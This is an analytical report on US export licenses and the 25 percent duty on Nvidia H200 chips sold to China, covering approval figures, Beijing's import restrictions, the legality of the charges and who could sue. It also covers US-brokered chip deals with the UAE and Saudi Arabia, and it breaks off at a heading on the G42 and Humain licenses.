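If an H200 sells for $30,000 and customs values it at that price, the 25 percent duty is $7,500 and Nvidia keeps $22,500. To keep $30,000, Nvidia would have to raise the price to $40,000, because the duty would rise to $10,000.

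Customs does not have to base the duty on the price the Chinese buyer finally pays. If the declared value at the border were $20,000 and the buyer later paid $30,000, the 25 percent duty would be $5,000, or about 17 percent of the sale. A tariff can therefore raise less than the 25 percent of sales that Trump had announced, though the values Nvidia declares are not public.

The duty is large but would hardly make the sales unprofitable. Nvidia's gross margin across all its products was 75 percent in the quarter to July 26, 2026, so goods it sold for $30,000 cost about $7,500 to produce. If the H200 were typical, the duty would roughly double the cost of supplying the chip and still leave Nvidia with about half the price as gross profit. Something other than the duty must therefore explain why sales fell far short of the approved numbers.

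BIS approved exports of an estimated 579,868 H200s to China between December 2025 and May 2026. If Nvidia had shipped all of them at an assumed price of $30,000 each, the sales would have been worth about $17.4 billion, and the government might have expected about $4.35 billion in duty. That duty figure is a ceiling and does not show what the Treasury received.

### What BIS approved, and for whom

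The number of approved chips comes from records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026, under a disclosure power in ECRA. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) puts the requested sales at 3.4 million chips and the approvals at more than 879,000. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact approved total. J News Network reports that 3,444,160 chips were requested and that the approvals covered 21 applications.

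EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) breaks down much of the total by seller and buyer. The table below combines subsidiaries with their parent companies.

| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent (games and messaging) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance (owner of TikTok) | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
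| Alibaba (online retail and cloud computing) | 75,000 | None listed | 75,000 |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | None listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | None listed | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu (internet search) | 43,000 | None listed | 43,000 |
| BYD (electric cars) | 4,000 | None listed | 4,000 |
| Others, by subtraction | Probably 307,868 | Probably none | 307,868 |
| All buyers | Probably 579,868 | Probably 300,000 | 879,868 |

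The estimate of 579,868 H200s assumes that AMD had no approvals beyond the four in the table. There is some support for this. The number 75,000 recurs so often that BIS probably treated it as the most one seller could send to one buyer. If so, the remaining 307,868 chips must have gone to at least five more buyers. Five more would bring Nvidia's named buyers from five to ten, which matches earlier reporting, mentioned by The Express Tribune, that Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies. This is still an inference, and a single additional AMD license would lower the H200 figure.

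BIS approved about a quarter of what the companies asked for. Some applications may have been pending, and BIS can also approve an application for a smaller quantity. It seems to have done this when Nvidia requested 445,000 chips for Tencent in one application and got approval for 75,000. A BIS spokesperson said that Congress had also received information about denials, so outright refusals explain part of the gap.

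Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, thought the approvals were "not that many" and saw no sign that officials were approving everything. Others were alarmed by who the buyers were. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies. Together they account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent. Some approved buyers were added to that list only after BIS had cleared their licenses, according to Inquisitr. In the same article, Chris McGuire, a former US official, objects that such companies received over 30 percent of the AI chips "sent to China". That percentage matches the approvals, but the records don't show that those companies received any chips.

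Nvidia's applications also named two little-known Chinese firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, which the committee's chairman, Brian Mast, called suspected "smuggling fronts". Mast said it would be a serious concern if BIS had approved sales to them, but he did not say that it had. According to the committee, Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as low in every application.

### How Beijing held the chips back

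Nvidia says that the Chinese government restricted sales of both the H20 and the H200 after Washington had licensed them.

Beijing first responded to the H20 by publicly questioning whether it had built-in vulnerabilities. It did so after members of Congress proposed bills that would require certain features in advanced chips. Nvidia's filing discusses possible mandates for mechanisms that could track a chip or slow it down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips had any vulnerabilities, but says Beijing's questions discouraged customers. The episode shows that a security measure that makes a chip more acceptable to Washington can make it less acceptable to Beijing, even while it is only a proposal.

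Chinese antitrust officials added to the pressure on September 15, 2025, with a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the terms on which China approved its earlier purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment. The officials objected that Nvidia had offered Chinese customers degraded products, which it did to comply with US export controls. Beijing also restricted the undegraded H200 when it became available a few months later, although selling Chinese customers a better chip should have helped address that objection.

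Nvidia also says Chinese officials have encouraged companies to buy from domestic chipmakers and discouraged them from buying, importing or using its data center products. It adds that a Chinese agency has endorsed standards for how much computing a chip in a new or renovated data center should deliver for its power use and memory bandwidth. The company warns that China could apply or change these standards in a way that effectively excludes Nvidia's chips, even if the United States lifted its export restrictions.

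For the H200, the main obstacle was China's import approval. The Express Tribune reports that Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports because it wants to depend less on US technology, even though Chinese companies need increasing computing power for AI. Several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each in the months before November 2026. Beijing therefore seems to have rationed the chips to ease the shortage for its leading companies without letting Nvidia regain its market.

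The policy makes sense from Beijing's point of view. Washington had cut off H20 sales in April 2025 without warning Nvidia in time to save its inventory, and a Chinese company that built its data centers around the H200 would risk a similar cutoff. Orders for American chips also take business from the Chinese firms that Beijing hopes will replace American suppliers. Nvidia says its exclusion from the Chinese market has helped its competitors build larger communities of developers and customers. In the meantime, the policy leaves Chinese AI companies with less computing power.

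The H200 arrangement looks more like an American decision that Trump had discussed with China's president beforehand than an agreement "negotiated by Washington and Beijing", as The Express Tribune calls it. China evidently didn't feel bound to let the chips in, which would be odd if it had negotiated the agreement.

### What China received and what the Treasury got

Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. When David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, testified to the House committee on February 24, 2026, Nvidia had still not sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Nvidia dates its first H200 licenses to that month. The records that Congress released list the licensed transactions as "Approved, not shipped" as of May 11.

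Shipments began before the end of July. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told the committee that month that there had been "very few" shipments, according to J News Network. In the quarter to July 26, H200s for China brought in less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data center revenue. On August 28, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company had shipped its first H200s and still expected no revenue from such sales.

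That forecast was too low. Nvidia had assumed no revenue from data center computing products in China for the quarter to October 25, but it sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. On November 17, Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was no longer shipping them to China. She didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia again left these sales out of its forecast for the following quarter. Nvidia had made the same assumption in August and still sold chips, but this time it also said that it had stopped shipping.

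At the assumed price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 H200s, and the previous quarter's sales would add fewer than 30,000. So by late October, Chinese customers had probably paid for no more than about 110,000 H200s, less than a fifth of the number that BIS had approved by May. This estimate is rough because the real price may differ and some of the revenue may be for complete systems instead of single chips. The released records don't show whether AMD delivered any of its 300,000 chips.

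The Express Tribune reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, waiting for Beijing to let them into mainland China, but this figure is hard to reconcile with the others. It is more than all the H200s that BIS is known to have approved, and Nvidia would have needed licenses to send them even to Hong Kong, which US rules treat as part of China. At $30,000 each, the chips would be worth $18 billion, more than five times Nvidia's reported sales over the two quarters. BIS may have approved more chips after May, and Nvidia may not yet have counted chips in storage as sold. The figure may also be wrong. Nvidia's accounts are a more reliable guide to what customers had paid for.

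No official total for the duty on these chips appears to be public. If customs valued them at their sale price, the duty on $2.4 billion of sales would be $600 million, and the previous quarter would add at most about $220 million. A total of roughly $800 million would be far more than the H20 share could have raised, but less than a fifth of the $4.35 billion ceiling. The true figure could be lower if the declared values were below the sale prices. It could be much higher if Nvidia brought many chips through the United States and then failed to sell them, which must have happened if the reports from Hong Kong are right and those chips followed the licensed route.

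## Is it lawful to charge for an export license, and who could sue?

The government's 15 percent share of H20 sales was probably illegal, because Congress has banned fees for export license applications. The 25 percent duty on the H200 is easier to defend, but a court might well treat it as a license fee or an export tax even though customs officers collect it. As of early December 2026, no company, customer or state appears to have sued to stop either charge. The companies that pay have good reasons not to sue, and most other possible plaintiffs would struggle to show that winning would help them.

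In August 2025, White House spokesperson Karoline Leavitt said the Commerce Department was still working out the legality and mechanics of the H20 deal, Tom's Hardware reported.

### The ban on license fees

Section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code bars BIS from charging a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The ban also covers other authorizations and requests under the same rules, so BIS could not avoid it by renaming the license.

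By Trump's account, the H20 payment was for permission to sell the chip. According to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions*, Trump told reporters that when Nvidia's Jensen Huang asked to sell it, he answered, "I want you to pay us as a country something". Trump asked for 20 percent, and they settled on 15.

The government's best reply is to read the ban narrowly. Congress listed the stages of handling an application, and Nvidia could go through all of them without paying, then owe money only if it sold chips. A BIS official told Export Compliance Daily that the licenses did not explicitly make the deal a condition, so the government could call it a separate agreement. Thea Kendler, who oversaw export licensing at BIS under President Biden, found the legal authority "murky" even for such a side deal.

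This reading is hard to accept because considering an application means deciding whether to grant it. If that decision depended on a promise to pay, the payment was connected with the consideration, regardless of when the money was due. This reading would also mean that Congress barred BIS from charging $100 to read an application but let it charge hundreds of millions of dollars to approve one. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) points out that no court appears to have interpreted the ban, so how judges would read it is uncertain.

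For the H200, the administration moved the payment to a different statute and agency. Vivian Dong, a lawyer at the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, argues in *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (2026) that this changed only where the government collects the money, and calls the duty the price of using the licensing channel. The timing supports that view, since the duty and the new licensing policy took effect on the same day, five weeks after Trump announced the sales and the payment together. Legal commentary on LexBlog also treats the two measures as implementing one arrangement. The words "in connection with" are arguably broad enough to cover a fee that the government imposes under another law.

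The facts favor the government more for the H200 than they did for the H20. An importer owes the duty when the chips arrive, even if BIS later refuses the license. The duty also applies to chips intended for any customer outside the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). The importer would therefore owe the duty on an H200 that passed through California on its way to a German carmaker, although the sale would generally need no license. The seller of an H200 made in Arizona for a Chinese customer would need a license but owe no duty.

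These examples are mostly hypothetical, because Nvidia's H200s come from Taiwan and nobody has much reason to route a German order through California. Nearly all the chips on which the duty is paid are on their way to China under a license, so it seems a court could treat the duty as a charge on licensed exports. It also seems possible that a court would follow the legal form and treat it as an import duty, since it applies whether or not anyone has applied for a license.

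### A fee, a tax or a royalty?

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, so an agency needs permission from Congress to raise money, regardless of what the fee ban covers. In *National Cable Television Association v. United States*, the Supreme Court considered a federal regulator's charges on cable companies. Dong explains that the Court read a general statute on agency charges as allowing fees that recover the cost of a specific service, but not charges that raise revenue more broadly, because those look like taxes.

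Neither chip charge appears to be based on the cost of providing a service. At the assumed price of $30,000 per chip, the duty on the 75,000 H200s that BIS approved for Tencent would be about $563 million. The duty on an order for 750 chips would be about $5.6 million, though BIS would have to make many of the same checks on the buyer.

The government doesn't own Nvidia's chips as it owns the oil under federal land, so it would have trouble defending the 15 percent share as a term of a bargain, like the royalty an oil company pays to drill there. It gave Nvidia a regulatory permission, and Congress had authorized it to grant or refuse such permissions for reasons of security and foreign policy. If officials could sell them, any agency that issues permits could levy its own taxes.

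A better answer is that *National Cable* interpreted a statute, so Congress can still authorize a charge that exceeds an agency's costs if it does so clearly. That argument doesn't support the 15 percent share, because the administration does not seem to have named a statute authorizing it. Trump did name Section 232 for the 25 percent duty, so the separation-of-powers objection to the duty depends on whether that law covers what he did.

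### Section 232 and chips that are only passing through

Under Section 232, the president may "adjust the imports" of an article after the Commerce Secretary finds that it is arriving "in such quantities or under such circumstances" as to threaten national security. The Supreme Court held in 1976 that the president could do this by charging money as well as by limiting quantities.

On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorize tariffs. The Court contrasted that law with Section 232, which does authorize duties. This helps the administration against anyone who argues that Section 232 allows no tariffs, but it doesn't settle whether a tariff on chips in transit "adjusts" imports. The ruling also means that if a court struck down the chip duty, Trump could not reimpose it under the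 emergency law.

The duty does not address the problem it is supposed to solve. According to the proclamation that imposed it, the Commerce Secretary had found that American factories make too few semiconductors, which leaves the country dependent on foreign supply. A duty meant to reduce that dependence would presumably cover the foreign chips that Americans use, but the proclamation exempts chips for American data centers, repairs, research, startups, consumer products, civil industry and government. It also lets the Secretary exempt any other use that he decides would strengthen the supply chain or domestic manufacturing. The Congressional Research Service could not tell whether any chip that stayed in the country would be subject to the duty.

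So the duty applies to chips that enter the United States only because BIS requires testing there, and that will soon leave again. These chips do not deepen American dependence on Taiwan. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the policy could be described as "adjusting imports to impose tariffs", which is the reverse of what Congress authorized. It also notes that the arrangement became public four months before the Secretary's report, and that the report did not appear to be public in March 2026.

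In the government's defense, an exporter could avoid the duty by making its chips in the United States. A plant that served Chinese orders in peacetime could supply the Pentagon in a crisis, so the duty has some logical connection to the Secretary's finding. But the incentive looks weak. The H200 is an older chip, Beijing restricts its import, and BIS can revoke a license without notice, so a company would be rash to build a factory just to avoid the duty on those sales. Still, courts have traditionally given presidents some deference under tariff statutes, and a weak incentive might be enough. That deference may be shrinking, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* made judges less willing to accept the executive's reading of a law.

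### Is it a tax on exports?

Congress could repeal the fee ban or rewrite Section 232, but it could not authorize a charge that violates the Export Clause. The clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on "Articles exported from any State".

The Supreme Court has applied the Export Clause to more than taxes on the goods themselves. It struck down a tax on bills of lading, the shipping documents that accompany cargo. In *Thames and Mersey*, it rejected a stamp tax on marine insurance policies for exports because it considered the insurance integral to exporting, and it rejected another tax on export insurance in *United States v. IBM*. But the Court has allowed general taxes that exporters pay along with everyone else, including a tax on the net income of a company that mainly exported. The government can therefore tax Nvidia's profits from China like the company's other profits. The 15 percent share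 is different because it applied only to sales of particular chips to China.

The government may also charge exporters a user fee, but the fee has to pay for something the government provides and match the exporter's use of it fairly closely. In *United States Shoe* (1998), the government defended a charge on commercial cargo leaving American ports as a user fee. The Supreme Court found that the charge "bears the indicia of a tax", as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* recounts.

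In *Trafigura*, a case about a charge on exported oil, the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court considered whether the charge depended on the quantity or value of the exports, and how closely it was connected to government services. Both factors count against treating the two chip charges as user fees, because the charges depend on the value of the exports and have little connection to government services. Erik Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that a docking fee at a government port would be a user fee, but that he could not see how anyone could call the chip payments one. The Tax Policy Center also considers the 15 percent share effectively an export tax, whatever the parties call it.

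The government's most promising reply for the H20 is that Nvidia can ship the chip directly from Taiwan to China, which makes it hard to call the chip an article exported "from any State". Dong acknowledges that some cases support this narrower reading, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on it directly. A Cato Institute commentary also finds the constitutional case weaker for chips shipped from abroad, but adds that the fee ban applies wherever the chips ship from. It is awkward for the government to claim control over a Taiwanese chip because of its American technology, then deny that the chip is an American export when the Constitution would forbid taxing it. But the Constitution's text favors the government, because an item can be under US control without being exported from a State.

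That defense is much harder to use for the H200, because the testing requirement means the chips leave from an American state. heise online's *AI Chips for China* describes the security review as a way to open a loophole in the ban on export taxes. Whether the loophole works depends on how much weight a court gives the label "import duty".

Calling the charge an import duty has some legal basis. According to White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, the duty applies to goods "entered for consumption", which in customs law means goods released into the American market. A company that imports steel, pays the duty and later ships the steel abroad has not paid an export tax, even if customs gives it no refund.

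The steel importer, though, owes the duty wherever the steel ends up. Suppose two identical H200s arrive on the same flight from Taipei. One goes to a data center in Texas, and its importer owes nothing, while the other goes to a laboratory and then to Shanghai, and its importer owes $7,500. The only relevant difference is that the second chip will leave the country. The Supreme Court has said that a general tax on property is allowed when it does not fall on goods "because of their intended exportation", and the chip duty seems to fall on them for exactly that reason. Dong adds that the Court judges a tax by its practical operation, not its name.

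The Congressional Research Service, writing two months after Dong, was less certain. The duty might apply to some chips for domestic use, and it would not apply to chips made in the United States, even if they went to China. If many chips fell into those two groups, the charge would look more like an ordinary tariff. Otherwise, the challengers seem to have the better argument.

### Consent and national security

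Nvidia and AMD agreed to the 15 percent share, but their consent doesn't settle whether the arrangement is lawful, because a company cannot give an agency powers that Congress withheld. If consent were enough, the fee ban would protect only applicants who refused to pay, and BIS could deny them licenses. Courts have also held, under the doctrine of "unconstitutional conditions", that the government can't always demand that someone give up a constitutional right in return for a benefit it was free to refuse.

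It's also doubtful that the agreement was fully voluntary, since the government had cut off Nvidia's H20 sales before offering a way to resume them. Nvidia's consent would matter more if it had made an unsolicited gift and would have received its licenses anyway.

BIS's national security defense is weaker for these payments than it is in general. Judges would be reluctant to second-guess the agency's opinion on whether the H20 could help the Chinese military, but a challenger can contest only the demand for money, as Dong proposes. The administration's own statements make this easier. Trump called the H20 "obsolete", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the chips raised no national security concerns that required controls, according to Fortune (2025). If so, the payment protected no security interest to which a court could defer. Even if the chips were dangerous, paying 15 percent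 did not reduce the danger.

The duty is better protected from legal challenge because the Commerce Secretary made a formal security finding before Trump imposed it. But the finding concerned America's dependence on foreign chips, so it would not directly support a charge whose real purpose was to profit from sales to China.

### Four charges compared

The same rules would also affect more modest charges, for example if BIS charged $500 per application or billed exporters for the cost of inspecting their customers' data centers.

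| Charge | Ban on license fees | Permission from Congress | Export Clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 for each application | Clearly barred | The ban overrides any general power to charge fees | Probably allowed if it reflects the cost of processing |
| Levy that recovers inspection costs | Barred for inspections before approval, uncertain for later ones | BIS would need a statute that allows it | Probably allowed if it follows actual costs |
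| 15 percent share of H20 sales | Probably barred | No statute identified | Not a user fee, but the clause may not cover chips shipped from Taiwan |
| 25 percent duty on H200s | Uncertain | Section 232, if the duty really adjusts imports | Probably barred if the court looks beyond the import label |

A processing fee is the smallest charge, but it violates the statute most clearly because Congress specifically prohibited such fees. The Constitution would probably allow one, and the State Department charges arms makers fixed fees under a different law. Congress could lift the prohibition by repealing one sentence of the statute.

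Whether BIS can charge an inspection levy depends largely on when the inspection takes place. If American officials visit a data center in Johor before BIS decides on the license, the visit is part of considering the application, and BIS can't charge for it. If they go back a year later to check that the chips are still there, the connection with the application is weaker. Even then, the levy should match the cost of the inspection. An inspection that costs $20,000 would justify a bill of $20,000 whether the site held 100 chips or 10,000. If BIS charged 1 percent of the shipment's value instead, the levy would resemble the cargo charge in *United States Shoe*, even if all the money went to the inspectors.

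### How to get past ECRA's limits on review

A company that believes a federal agency has broken the law normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside unlawful or poorly reasoned decisions. Congress ruled out such suits for most export control decisions in Section 4821 of the U.S. Code, which exempts functions under ECRA from the Act's main provisions on rulemaking and judicial review. The Export Administration Act of 1979 had a similar exemption and, according to the National Academies, was the only major export control statute with one at the time.

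Courts can still hear claims that an agency has plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Dong argues that the fee ban is such a prohibition, whereas the plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS's authority could not point to a specific command that BIS had violated.

That argument is stronger for the H20 than for the H200. Even if a judge concluded after careful study that "in connection with" covered the H200's import duty, the government could argue that a violation so hard to find is not plain. A plaintiff might therefore lose despite having the better reading of the fee ban.

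Under *Webster v. Doe*, which Dong cites, courts can hear constitutional claims unless Congress has clearly excluded them. ECRA contains no such exclusion, so claims that the charges are unauthorized taxes or violate the Export Clause could go ahead even if the fee-ban claim failed.

An importer could also challenge the H200 duty as a tariff, because Trump imposed it under Section 232 and the exemption covers only functions under ECRA. Such cases usually go to the Court of International Trade. On August 3, 2026, 25 states sued there over duties on goods from 60 trading partners and told the court that it had already ruled against two earlier tariff attempts by the administration, according to Xinhua's *25 U.S. states sue Trump administration over Section 301 tariffs* (2026). In an argument similar to that of the chip duty's critics, the states say that officials used concerns about forced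 labor as a pretext to restore tariffs that the courts had struck down. The White House replies that the statute it used this time has proved legally durable.

### Why the companies that pay keep quiet

A plaintiff in federal court must show standing, which requires a concrete injury that is traceable to the government's conduct and that a ruling could remedy. A company that has paid an unlawful charge easily meets this test because it has lost money and the court can order a refund.

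Nvidia may still be better off paying the duty than suing, because if a court struck it down, the government could respond by refusing the licenses. On a $30,000 H200, Nvidia would make a gross profit of roughly $15,000 with the duty, $22,500 without it, and nothing without a license. Even if Nvidia were certain to win in court, suing would raise its expected profit on future sales only if it had more than a two-in-three chance of keeping its licenses afterward.

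This calculation leaves out refunds, which could make a lawsuit more attractive, and the risk of angering officials who decide on the company's other applications. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to stop shipping H200s to China may have slightly strengthened its reasons to sue, since it now has fewer sales to lose and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars in past duties to recover. But it still depends on BIS for licenses elsewhere.

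In August 2025, Nvidia warned investors that the 15 percent demand could "subject us to litigation" and help competitors without such arrangements (Lee, 2025, *Does White House Stand Between Nvidia and $50 Billion?*). Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, did not expect Nvidia or AMD to sue over something they had agreed to, but he told Export Compliance Daily that other exporters eventually would if such fees became institutionalized. An exporter with thin margins would have more reason to sue, because a 25 percent charge could wipe out its profit and leave it with little to lose by suing.

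A trade association might give companies some protection by suing on their behalf, though officials would know which companies belong to it. An association can sue if at least one member could sue on its own, if the case fits the association's mission, and if the members don't need to take part individually. Dong suggests the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, AMD and Intel.

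### Competitors, customers and states

Dong argues that many others have standing too. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon now face more competition from Nvidia at home. Amazon and Oracle rent computing power to Chinese companies, and those customers may rent less if they can buy H200s. AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the Chinese companies that receive the chips. A plaintiff does not have to be in the same line of business as the company that benefits. The federal appeals court in Washington, for example, let oil companies challenge an environmental rule that helped biofuel producers.

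The licenses, not the charge, harm the competitors who would sue. If a court canceled only the charge, Nvidia could sell the same chips to China more cheaply, and its competitors would be worse off than before. Dong argues that the licenses should be voided too, because Trump's own statements suggest he would not have allowed the sales without the payment. That argument is plausible for the H20 but harder to make for the H200, because BIS gave other reasons for its January rule and did not mention money in it. A competitor would probably have to persuade the court to void the licenses as well, and would again face the limits on judicial review and judges' caution about national security.

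American chip buyers face the same problem. A university or cloud company could say that Chinese orders had delayed its own or raised the price. So could Apple or Qualcomm, which rely on the same Taiwanese factories for their own chips. Each would need evidence that Nvidia's certification about American orders was wrong, and would have to show that canceling the payment would get it chips sooner.

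Chinese buyers could object to the charge itself. In *General Motors Corp. v. Tracy*, the Supreme Court accepted that customers can challenge a tax on their supplier. But they must bear at least part of the cost, and Nvidia says it has passed none of the tariff on. The buyers also have little desire to sue because, as Dong notes, they would almost certainly accept a surcharge in return for access to the chips.

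If Nvidia bears the whole cost, the states that tax its profits have a better claim. Most states calculate a company's tax in the following way:

State tax = state tax rate × company's net income × (sales in the state ÷ sales everywhere)

The charge reduces a company's net income, so it also reduces the state tax on that income. Suppose that Nvidia paid $600 million in duty, that a state taxed profits at 9 percent, and that a tenth of Nvidia's sales took place there. The state would lose $600 million × 0.09 × 0.1, or $5.4 million. The Supreme Court has recognized the loss of specific tax revenue as an injury that gives a state standing. California, where Nvidia and AMD have their headquarters, has shown that it is willing to sue the administration. It was among the 25 states that sued over tariffs in August 2026.

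The government would answer that without the charge there would have been no licensed sales, and so no profits from China for California to tax. Competitors also have to show that the sales would stop without the payment, whereas a state has to show that they would continue. For the H200, the state's position seems easier to defend, because BIS justified its new policy without relying on the revenue. A state would therefore be a more promising plaintiff than a competitor, though each state would have to prove its loss under its own tax law.

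### Who has sued so far

The closest thing to a test case is a dispute over Nvidia's records. Two stockholders sued the company in Delaware on January 14, 2026, the day Trump imposed the duty. They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements with the White House and the Commerce Department, according to *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China* (Montgomery, 2026). They argued that ECRA forbids the government from demanding payment for a license, but they asked the court only for access to documents, not to end the arrangement. No outcome appears to be public.

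The documents could still show whether Nvidia ever signed an H20 agreement, what the government promised in return, and whether the directors took legal advice. Shareholders often use company records to prepare a suit against directors. In such a suit, Nvidia's directors could have to defend their decision to pay, even if the company never challenged the government.

In March 2026 an investor in the chipmaker Intel sued the company's chief executive and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over Intel's sale of a 10 percent stake to the government. Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026) reports that the suit also names the Commerce Department. An Nvidia shareholder could try a similar suit. The Intel case itself is unlikely to settle what the fee ban means, because it concerns shares and not export licenses.

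Congress could also let companies recover their money without suing their regulator. The proposed BIS License Fee Prohibition Act would require the government to return any fee connected with an export license to the license holder, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats. But the sponsors wrote it in response to the 15 percent share, and the government could argue that the bill doesn't cover an import duty.

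## How does the United States broker chip sales to partner governments?

The United States brokers chip sales by agreeing on broad terms with a buyer's government and then approving particular companies in that country. It has done this with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia since May 2025, and it made a similar deal with Qatar in November 2026. The public record is fairly good on how many chips the United States approved but much poorer on what the other governments owe in return.

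### The plan for country limits

The Biden administration released the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before it left office. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner describes the rule's three tiers of countries: allies could import chips without limit, embargoed states could import none, and all other countries, including Israel and the Gulf monarchies, faced a quota.

The Biden White House put the basic quota at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips per country through 2027. A government could double this to 100,000 by signing an agreement with the United States on export controls, technology security and clean energy. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for separate allowances, of up to 320,000 chips for a firm from a middle-tier country. The Washington Examiner's figure of 350,000 for the country quota seems closer to this company allowance.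 Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains that the rule also covered model weights and set security requirements for storing advanced chips.

The Diffusion Rule already involved some bargaining, since a government could get more chips by signing an agreement. But the reward was public and would have been the same for every middle-tier country, including Kenya and the UAE.

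BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, 2025, two days before that period ended, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). BIS promised a replacement but did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026. For those eighteen months, a friendly government had no general rule showing how many chips it could expect, so one that wanted a large number had good reason to negotiate.

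### G42, Huawei and Microsoft

The United States had brokered a deal in the Gulf before. In late 2023, it expanded its export controls and effectively barred sales of Nvidia's best chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE because both had close technology ties to Chinese companies. *Trump's AI thaw*, from the European Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the change halted or delayed major Gulf projects, and that Chinese firms then offered AI platforms with few or no limits on their use.

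G42, an AI group in Abu Dhabi, had the most to lose. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. G42 had worked closely with Chinese companies, but after the new conditions it began to "rip out and replace" its Huawei hardware, as Vandenbroeck recounts in an online history of the Gulf's AI deals.

In April 2024 Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft's president joined G42's board, and the two companies signed binding security assurances that they had worked out with the US and UAE governments. The New York Times reported that then Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had traveled to the UAE twice to discuss security arrangements. The deal counts as brokering, even though it was a private share purchase, because officials helped set the terms and both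 sides knew that G42's access to American chips depended on them.

The first chips went to Microsoft's own data centers in the UAE. Microsoft later said the Biden administration had licensed it to ship the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. An American operator therefore kept control of the hardware. G42 had to give up its Chinese equipment before it received any comparable license. The Trump administration also relied on American operators in its Gulf deals but was more willing to let G42 receive chips directly.

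### What each side promised in May 2025

Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in the same week that BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi on May 15, he and the UAE's president attended the unveiling of a planned 10-square-mile AI campus with 5 gigawatts (GW) of data center capacity. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls it the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42 would build the campus and operate it with American partners.

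According to the statement, the UAE committed to take strict measures against diversion and to work with Washington on checking who uses the computers. The statement also describes the computing power as "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft and Amazon.

The White House said the UAE also promised to build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. If the UAE completes its campus, this would mean another 5 GW in the United States.

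The best-known figure from the trip comes from a Reuters report on a draft agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there. In one year, G42 alone would have received 100,000 chips, as many as a country that had signed an agreement could get over about three years under the Diffusion Rule. Neither government appears to have published the text of their framework, so the final terms may differ from the draft.

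In Saudi Arabia, companies announced the main chip numbers. Nvidia said it would sell several hundred thousand chips over five years to Humain, a state-owned AI company launched just before Trump arrived. The first would be 18,000 GB300s, from the Blackwell generation that came after the H200. The planned sales were private and still needed licenses. The Saudi government separately pledged to invest $600 billion in the United States.

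Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the Emirati agreement "a major milestone" toward American dominance in AI, according to The Cipher Brief, a national security news site. A group of Senate Democrats urged the administration to allow more scrutiny of the deals, but there was little text to examine yet. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* raised the possibility that the administration had not yet determined some crucial details.

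### The licenses for G42 and Humain

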